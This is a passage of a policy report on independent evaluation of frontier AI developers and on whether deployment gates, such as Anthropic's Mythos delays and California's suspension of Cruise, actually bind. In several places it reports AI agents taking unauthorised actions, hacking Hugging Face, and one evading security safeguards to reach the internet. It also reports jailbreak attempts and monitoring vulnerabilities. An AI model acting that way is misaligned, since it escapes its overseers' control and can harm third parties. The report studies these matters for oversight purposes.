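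METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that this was likely. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it.

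METR's own estimate left the same doubt. Using a version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

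Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR treated some of the inside evidence as very loose, including informal polls in which staff estimated that they worked, on average, about 12 times as fast as before.

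With a threshold of exactly 2 and this much uncertainty, even a fully informed outsider could not have given a firm yes or no. The review was useful mainly because the public learned from it that the answer was close.

#### What readers still could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Under these terms, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

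The redacted material included forecasts for future models. These became especially important five days later, when Anthropic declared the threshold met partly because of what it expected from such models. Readers could see METR's judgement, but they could not repeat its analysis or tell whether another expert would have read the evidence differently. METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

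Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted some of this criticism. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

The review also came late. METR published it 16 weeks after 15 July, when the threshold had plausibly been reached. A review published that late can correct the public record, but it cannot delay a use that began months earlier.

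### Embedded evaluators

On 15 October, shortly before METR finished that work, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports for a Japanese news site that the team has six members. They can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and have company hardware and workspace in its offices.

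Such evaluators can check a doubtful figure against the original records instead of waiting for the company to prepare an answer. They may also notice things that nobody thought to report. Over a long stay, they could check all three kinds of claim, including whether staff followed the promised process when a deadline was close.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. It has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

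METR comes close to meeting those conditions. Donors fund it, so it does not need Anthropic's money, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to do this work, and it needs the free use of models that several AI companies provide. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and no law requires it to keep them, so an evaluator that might lose its access has some reason to soften its criticism.

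METR's record gives some reassurance on this point. It called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, but returned to the company in August with more access. It also works with several developers, so it depends less on any one of them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

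What METR may publish about Anthropic has varied from one project to another:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 before release | The models, plus information that Anthropic supplied | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
| Review of the Risk Report on misalignment, October | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto publication or redact any part |
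| Review of the Risk Report on automated research, November | The private Risk Report, internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |
| Work with employee-like access, from October | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto over METR's risk analysis |

A right to veto does not always change the result. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that, after its comments, they made small changes to the wording but none to their conclusions. But readers cannot know how many unfavourable reviews were vetoed, and they cannot easily tell what a company's edits removed from a system card. METR (2026) deals with this in the summary for Mythos 5.2 by disclosing the terms at the top.

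The new terms are an improvement because they remove the veto, but the freedom to publish a conclusion is still less useful if the company can withhold the evidence for it. The arrangement would be easier to judge if METR published a finding that Anthropic strongly disliked, with enough evidence for others to test it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

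The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

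Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have a legitimate reason to speak to an evaluator and still pass on something that the company's rules protect. To decide between them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed, what OpenAI had authorised, and how it had treated similar breaches by people who worked on other things. None of that is public. Outsiders can still see some of OpenAI's work with METR, which on 22 October published the vulnerabilities that its employee and the Redwood employee had found in OpenAI's monitoring.

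Whoever is right, the dispute shows a weakness in voluntary evaluation. If the limits on what staff may tell an evaluator are unclear, cautious employees will say less, and the evaluator may not realise that anything is missing. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the Attorney General, but a private evaluator is not a public authority. A written agreement could help by naming the subjects that staff may discuss without asking first, and by having an outside person be the first to review any alleged breach.

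### The powers of device and bank inspectors

A hospital employee who shows a patient's file to an FDA inspector is in a clearer position, because the inspector has a legal right to see it. The table compares outside checkers in AI with inspectors in the two older fields.

| | METR at Anthropic | Illinois auditor, from 2028 | FDA inspector | Euro-area bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Anthropic | The developer | The FDA | The ECB and national supervisors |
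| Basis for access | Anthropic's agreement | State law | Federal law | EU law |
| What can follow a bad finding | Publication, possibly with redactions | A report to the company, which publishes a summary and a redacted copy | The FDA can disregard the data or bar an investigator | The ECB can restrict a model or require more capital |
| Who pays | Donors, with free use of models from AI companies | The developer, but the fee may not depend on the result | Taxpayers and fees from industry | Fees from banks |

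The power to compel access matters most, because a company that can decline requests can steer an inspector away from its weakest records without lying. In AI, the European Commission's powers are the nearest equivalent, but METR may learn more from its day-to-day access to Anthropic than it would from a formal request for documents.

An inspector who can impose a penalty also depends less on publicity. The ECB's restrictions on banks' internal models took effect without the public having to read the evidence behind them. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. It can only publish its findings and hope that customers, investors or officials respond, so every redaction weakens its main way of influencing the company.

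An inspector can be independent even if the inspected firm helps pay for the inspection. Device makers and banks both help fund their own supervision, but a bank cannot replace the ECB with a more lenient supervisor after a harsh inspection. An AI developer in Illinois will be able to choose a different auditor the following year, which puts pressure on auditors to be lenient. A state office could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors to companies and collecting the fees itself.

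Legal powers would not fix the tests, because inspectors would face the same weak elicitation and evaluation awareness as those a company invites in. FDA inspectors can compare a company's results with patients' files, and bank supervisors can count the days on which losses exceeded a forecast. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" in AI is ahead of the science. Companies do not make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure that risk.

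### Secrecy and security

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power or training are commercially sensitive. Attackers could use a full account of how a safeguard failed as instructions. If a method speeds up AI research, publishing it could accelerate the development that the threshold is meant to detect.

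Giving evaluators access creates risks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds secrets from several leading developers is an obvious target. Tests can also go wrong. AISI acknowledges that an AI system misbehaved during AISI's own testing.

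These are reasons to limit how many outsiders have access, make them work on secure machines, and delay or withhold some publication, but they are weaker reasons to let the company decide what an evaluator may see. Bank supervisors choose which of a bank's records to read, including the most sensitive ones, and keep most of what they learn confidential. A regulator of frontier AI could have the same full access and duty of secrecy.

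Redactions made for commercial secrecy deserve more suspicion than those made for security, because the company gains from them directly. The two reasons are hard to separate in Anthropic's case, because it said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information would protect both the public and Anthropic's lead. A second outsider, whom Anthropic did not choose, could read the redacted passages and report whether each redaction was necessary.

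Secrecy also does more harm in AI than in a field with settled methods. People can accept an accountant's opinion without seeing the receipts, because accountants follow published standards and another accountant would probably reach a similar result. METR's own staff disagreed about what their evidence meant, so its verdict cannot substitute for the evidence. Cotra worries that a field cannot develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement.

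Publishing forecasts after a delay might satisfy both sides. Anthropic could deposit its predictions for future models with an outside body now and publish them after a year, when they would be less useful to competitors. Anyone could then compare them with what happened and get a better idea of how far to trust the next forecast, though this would not have helped a reader in November 2026 check whether Anthropic had met its threshold.

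## Which gates have held back a deployment?

Regulators have blocked services that firms were ready to launch and halted others that were already running. Bank North closed in 2022 without getting permission to trade as a full bank, and the driverless-car company Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 and never got them back. AI companies have also delayed releases. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the general public for nine weeks in 2026. But these companies usually acted at their own discretion, not because a written rule required it.

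### A test for a binding gate

A gate was binding in a particular case if three things are true:

- The developer would otherwise have gone ahead.
- The gate delayed, narrowed or stopped the use.
- If the use later went ahead, it did so because the developer had met the requirement, not because somebody had changed it.

The invented company in the first section had a binding gate, which kept its model limited to 25 customers even though the sales director wanted to release it. If the board had then cut the 500-hour test to 100 hours and released the model, the gate would have failed the third condition.

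It is often hard to establish what a developer would have done without the gate. An announced launch date or a product already on sale is good evidence. A company's statement that it waited for safety reasons is weaker evidence, because the company may also have lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

The cause of a delay matters too, because a gate is a rule. If managers simply decide to wait, the delay doesn't show that a rule would hold them back when they were less cautious.

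### What a self-interested firm would do

A firm that cares only about its own profit will wait if

p × F + L > G.

F is the penalty for deploying early, p is the chance that the firm has to pay it, L is the firm's other expected losses from deploying early, and G is what it gains.

Suppose a new model would earn an AI company $100 million a month, or $60 million after running costs. If its safeguards need two more months of work, releasing it now would gain the company $120 million. If that release breaks the company's published framework, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Even if the company were certain to pay that penalty, the model would earn that much after running costs in 12 hours, and the state would have to prove 120 separate violations to cancel the gain.

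A larger penalty changes the result. If the company's annual turnover is $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent is $600 million, and a 20 per cent chance of paying it would offset the $120 million gain.

Besides paying fines, a company that broke its own safety rule might lose customers. At the same profit margin, losing 1 per cent of its $20 billion in sales for a year would also cost it $120 million. Researchers might resign, and anyone the model harmed might sue. These losses all belong in L, but nobody can estimate them accurately in advance. The inequality doesn't account for managers who may hold a model back because they think releasing it would be wrong, even if it would be profitable. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

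SB 53's penalty is too small to explain much of any long delay. If an American AI company waits for months, the reason is probably its reputation, staff, fear of lawsuits or managers' beliefs. A device maker, by contrast, has little to gain by launching early because it cannot lawfully sell an unapproved device.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which were stricter than those on any of its earlier models. They included more than 100 security controls, one of which limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would slow down a thief copying them and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

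Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, and described its decision to apply them as proactive. But by its own account, its policy at the time required them unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. On that reading, the policy already required the safeguards for Opus 4, and the decision was less voluntary than Anthropic suggested in its announcement.

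The rule also had a written requirement, which a separate Anthropic report sets out as seven criteria for showing that the safeguards are robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. But there is no evidence that the rule held anything back. Anthropic had expected since its previous model that it might soon need the safeguards, and it had them ready at launch. The safeguards narrowed the use only slightly, by blocking dangerous requests and occasionally a legitimate one.

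The case therefore does not pass the test, but the rule may still have worked. If a company expects a gate and builds its safeguards early, it can release the model on time and more safely. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, hoped for something like this. He suggests in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that other companies might improve their practices if Anthropic showed that it could constrain itself without an economic loss. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a gate that costs so little from one that has no effect.

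### Mythos-class models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model was the first in Anthropic's Mythos class, a tier above its Opus models, and could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic gave access to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, and restricted them to defensive security work.

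Before that, Anthropic had delayed wide use of the model by its own staff. Its *System Card* (2026) says that early signs of the model's abilities worried the company enough to arrange a 24-hour alignment review, the first of its kind. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

Anthropic also said in April what would have to change before everyone could have a model this capable: it would need new safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June, it decided that it had them and released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the main evidence:

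- Outsiders looking for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work as if the safeguards did not exist.
- An outside partner tried harmful one-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.
- The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

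The last finding was concerning, but Anthropic had not promised a perfect defence. It aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

The public also got a more restricted product than the partners did. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, an older model answers instead, as it does for most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards, remained available only to approved partners.

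This case passes most of the test. Anthropic normally sells its new models, so it would probably have sold this one. It released the model to the public after a nine-week wait, when it had built the safeguards it had said were missing. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. But in June, Anthropic expected very high demand and limited how long subscribers could use Fable 5 without paying extra, so a shortage of chips might have delayed a general release in April anyway.

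But no written rule required the delay. A footnote in the system card says Anthropic's decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks it does cover to be low. The condition Anthropic announced in April worked like a requirement, but the company created it for this model and gave no measure of "strong enough". Less cautious managers could have released the model in April without breaking the policy.

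#### The government's order

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls, which led Anthropic to shut the model down for everyone. Of these AI cases, this one provides the best evidence that a company would otherwise have continued. Fable 5 was already on sale, and Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

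Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

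Anthropic accepted other conditions besides the classifier in exchange for the lifting of the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company agreed to tell officials about malicious activity, look for and deal with security problems, and contribute to standards for later models. No published rule had required developers to do these things. The order stopped a use that the company wanted to continue, but the two sides worked out the requirements afterwards, so this was a restriction rather than a gate.

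The government may still have been right to act. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had decided the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get around those safeguards, the released version would carry much of the same risk. Anthropic replies that the Amazon technique elicited only routine defensive work and none of the model's unusual abilities. A rule written beforehand could have defined how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model from sale. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

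### The announcements of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed three separate delays. News reports often merged them:

| What Anthropic held back | Its reason | What it wants first |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next model, from November to January | Its alignment and the security of its weights fell short of a new, higher standard | Satisfactory progress by January, or the delay continues |
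| General release of some new frontier models | The classifiers that block misuse were not good enough | Better classifiers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | The model needed more testing, and the company's monitoring and controls needed strengthening | No stated condition |

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. A delay at this stage holds back a model that does not yet exist. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) correctly describes a training delay of at least six weeks, although its headline refers to a release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to a model's public release and its use by employees. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026)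 leads with the paused releases. A reader of the headlines could easily think that Anthropic had one finished model and would release it in January.

#### Delayed pre-training

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, six weeks would be almost half the lead. It would be 23 per cent of a six-month lead over Chinese developers, or 12 per cent of a 12-month lead. These fractions are right only if each week's delay in pre-training delays the finished model by a week.

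The pause may not have changed Anthropic's plans. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models. If so, it might have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither had evidence from inside the company. METR's evaluators, who have employee-like access, could check the earlier training schedule to find out.

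By Nolan's account, Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei described the training delay as a decision to require a higher standard than the company met at the time, and said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Anthropic's published policy did not call for the delay, even though the company had declared earlier that month that it had met its threshold for automated research. Unusually, the decision tightened a requirement, but the company has not published a standard outsiders could use to judge the restart.

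Investors did not seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Investors may have been reacting to other news, so the rise does not prove that they welcomed the delay, but it gives no support to the idea that any company that waits will see its share price fall.

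#### Paused releases and limited internal use

In the announcement, only the paused releases concern models that would otherwise have gone to the public. Amodei said the pause had delayed some launches because the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The gate will pass the test if the launches had dates and the models go out once the classifiers reach that standard, but Amodei names no models, dates or scores in the passage that Johnson quotes.

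It is also unclear whether a rule required the pause. Anthropic's policy commits it to keep its safeguards against known biological and chemical weapons, so the policy could have required a pause if a classifier for those weapons was weaker than the existing safeguards. Pausing over a classifier for cyberattacks would have been at Anthropic's discretion. Amodei refers only to "misuse", which could mean either.

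The limit on internal use is even harder to assess, since no customer was waiting for the model. It still matters because staff can use a model to do research or operate the company's systems long before the public sees it. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February covered the same danger. With this limit, Anthropic let some internal use continue while it worked on the controls. Anthropic did not publish a requirement with either delay.

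### Pauses at OpenAI and Google

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated training tasks) for several weeks and paused some tests of unreleased models' hacking skills. The company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems.

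This training would almost certainly have continued otherwise, because it was already running. Anthropic restarted most of the environments but kept some closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring tools. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job. This comes close to a binding gate on training, but Anthropic set it up after the incidents.

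OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face. A fixed-length pause can end before anyone has shown that the problem is solved. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

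OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra had a stronger basis in a written rule, because its framework requires a halt to developing Critical models, but OpenAI wrote the controls during the same weeks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It had not announced a launch date beforehand, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the rule delayed the release.

In an earlier case, on 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a model that the company had planned to release the following week. Altman said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. Anyone would be able to download the model's weights, so the company could not recall it after release. OpenAI then trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattack, and concluded that even this version did not reach the High level. It released the model on 5 August without changing its thresholds.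 Of the AI cases, this one comes closest to passing the whole test, though OpenAI had already postponed the model once for other reasons, and Altman did not say whether the framework required the extra tests.

In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off Google's early alert for help with biological and chemical weapons. Google released the model with extra safeguards and reported no delay, so its public record is closer to that of Claude Opus 4.

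### Bank North

Bank North planned to lend to small and medium-sized British businesses. It received a restricted licence in August 2021 and entered mobilisation, where it could hold only £50,000 of deposits. It could not raise the capital it needed to leave mobilisation, and in October 2022 it announced that it would wind down.

The bank wanted to go ahead, since it had hired staff, applied for a licence and looked for investors for more than a year. The regulators did not lower the capital requirement for it. The gate therefore passes the test, although the third condition never arose because the bank never fully opened.

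Bank North decided not to open when it could not find investors, because regulators required it to have capital first. Without that requirement, it could have taken insured deposits, lent them out and hoped to find capital later. If the loans had then gone bad, deposit insurance would have borne much of the loss. Because the bank never opened, the loss fell on its owners and staff.

Bank North might still have been a good bank. Investors were cautious in 2022, when interest rates were rising quickly, and even a sound bank might have failed to raise money. The gate may therefore have blocked a safe use, one of the two errors described in the first section.

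### Driverless cars in California

California opens its roads to driverless cars in stages. A company first tests its cars with a human driver ready to take over, then without one, and can then apply to offer them to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

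By the summer of 2023, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, had passed most of the gates. On 10 August, the commission voted three to one to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire crews. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

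On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise did not at first show officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had played them the whole video.

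The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise could still test with a driver in the car. It stopped its driverless cars across the country, recalled 950 of them to update their software, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it resumed driving in a few cities with people behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had regained its California permits.

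The suspension easily passes the test. Cruise was running the service on the day it lost the permits, and the DMV did not relax its conditions to let the cars back. A regulation let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company's cars posed an unreasonable risk, but officials had to judge whether Cruise's did. The earlier gate had worked less well. The commission had widened Cruise's permission less than two months before the accident, and the DMV acted only after someone was badly hurt.

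The case also shows how little the fines mattered. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $500,000 in a criminal case, in which it admitted submitting a false report. These payments totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the company. In the inequality, F was far smaller than L because the state could take away Cruise's right to operate.

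Waymo kept its permits, and in 2024 the commission let it expand to Los Angeles. Because each permit named a particular firm, California could stop only the company it distrusted. Otherwise it might have had to shut down the whole industry.

### Why refusal rates mislead

None of these cases would appear in a count of refused applications, because regulators had approved Bank North's restricted licence and Cruise's permits, and the AI companies never applied for approval.

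Suppose 100 firms are thinking of opening a bank. After meeting the regulator, 40 give up. The other 60 apply, 12 withdraw, and the regulator refuses three and approves 45. The official refusal rate is 3 out of 48 decisions, or about 6 per cent, but 55 of the 100 firms never open. The gate may have stopped as few as three or as many as 55. To find out, someone would have to ask the 52 that gave up or withdrew whether the requirements were the reason.

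A company can also avoid a strict gate by deploying elsewhere. In 2025, Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Texas, where the rules were lighter. In the San Francisco area, it offered rides with a person in the driver's seat and did not apply that year for California's driverless permits. California's gate probably limited what Tesla did there, even though the state did not refuse it a permit.

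A high refusal rate can make a gate look stricter than it is. The rate may reflect weak applicants, and some refusals are temporary. For example, makers of medical devices may revise a trial plan and win approval at the second attempt. The length of the delay and what the firm changed during it are more informative than the refusal rate.

No refusal rate is available for AI companies, because a developer that decides against releasing a model usually has no duty to say so. A developer could fill this gap with little effort by giving an outside evaluator its planned release dates and the requirements for each stage. The evaluator could later report how often the developer missed a date, why, and whether the requirements had changed by the time the model came out.

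### What the binding cases have in common

The table applies the test to the main cases.

| Case | Would it have gone ahead? | What changed | How it ended | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Yes | Stricter safeguards, no known delay | Released as planned, so far as outsiders know | Written policy, applied with caution |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, 2025 | Yes, the following week | Release delayed by about three weeks | Released after more tests | Unclear |
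| Mythos-class models, 2026 | Probably | General release delayed by nine weeks | Released with new safeguards | Discretion |
| Fable 5 export controls, 2026 | Yes, already on sale | 19 days offline | New classifier and negotiated commitments | Government discretion |
| Anthropic's paused releases, 2026 | Apparently | Some launches pushed back | No published end date | Unclear |
| Anthropic's next pre-training, 2026 | Probably | At least six weeks' delay | Due to restart in January | Discretion |
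| Bank North, 2022 | Yes | Never opened fully | Closed | Written rule |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes, already operating | Driverless service stopped | Closed without regaining its permits | Official judgement under a written rule |

The two firms that never resumed both needed an outsider's permission, which fits the inequality. A company that controls its own gate can always start again when waiting becomes too expensive. Cruise could not reopen its service in California just by deciding that its cars were safe.

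The longer AI delays were easier to bear because the companies had other business to continue. Anthropic sold its older models and served its Mythos partners while it built the safeguards. Revolut kept serving its existing customers during mobilisation. Bank North had salaries to pay and almost no income, so it could not wait for conditions to improve. A regulator that wants to enforce a gate without bankrupting sound firms should therefore allow them a narrower use that can cover their costs while they wait.

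Several of the restrictions came after a visible failure: a jailbreak, agents breaking out of their tests, or an injury to a pedestrian. Such failures make it easier for a company or an official to justify stopping. A capability threshold is meant to make developers act before anything goes wrong. Mythos Preview is the best AI example of a long delay based on test results alone, but no threshold existed in that case.

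The cases also differ in how easily an outsider could see that the requirement was unmet. Whether Bank North had enough capital for its first 12 months of full operation was a yes-or-no question, and a bank's trading desk that fails its numerical tests automatically loses permission to use its model. Whether safeguards are "strong enough" or progress is "satisfactory" is far more open to argument. If Anthropic begins pre-training in January, the public will know that the delay is over, but not whether the company met its higher standard, unless Anthropic publishes that standard or lets METR report on it.

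## How do organisations reach a looser stage without meeting the requirement?

An organisation can reach the next stage without meeting a requirement if somebody changes the rule, reads it differently or finds a use it doesn't cover. This is sometimes justified, because some requirements are misguided and others turn out to be impossible to meet. But companies often give outsiders the same explanation whether their reason for changing a rule is good or bad.

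### Rewriting the rule

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights from theft, days before applying it for the first time. The version in force since March covered criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but did not require Anthropic to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign government.

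Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened the exception to cover anyone a state had compromised and all "sophisticated" insiders. It counted employees as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they had continuing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections eight days later, on 22 May. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under those protections.

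In its changelog, reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and gave a reason for it at each threshold that had required this standard. One threshold concerned people with basic training who want to make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic thought this would become a serious danger only if many people had an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The other threshold concerned AI that could replace a junior researcher. There, Anthropic mainly feared that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which it could do without being stolen.

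The first argument has a gap, because a thief could sell or publish the weights, giving many people an unguarded model. The exception might also cover much of the technical staff, and the policy gives no number. Outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that does not defend against the employees best placed to steal the weights may therefore be less able to stop the criminals it still promises to defend against.

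The timing is harder to defend than the reasoning. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, the company had no urgent need to change the text that week. If it did not, the policy would have required the company to take interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, delete the weights. There may be an innocent explanation; for example, staff preparing for the launch might have noticed that the wording required more than anyone had intended. Outsiders cannot tell from the policy or its changelog which happened.

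Anthropic had dropped another commitment that spring. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 while ASL-4 was still undefined. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The May 2025 policy did define two capability thresholds that Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, so the company could test whether a model had reached them, but the policy left the details of the safeguards to a later update.

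#### Version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment, which many readers had taken as a promise to pause if the safeguards were late.

Anthropic's main worry was that careless rivals would set the pace, but it also gave reasons from its experience with the old policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to do so. Governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards Anthropic might eventually need were beyond any single company. RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop the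 most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

As GovAI explains, the old policy also gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to buy very expensive safeguards or to pause.

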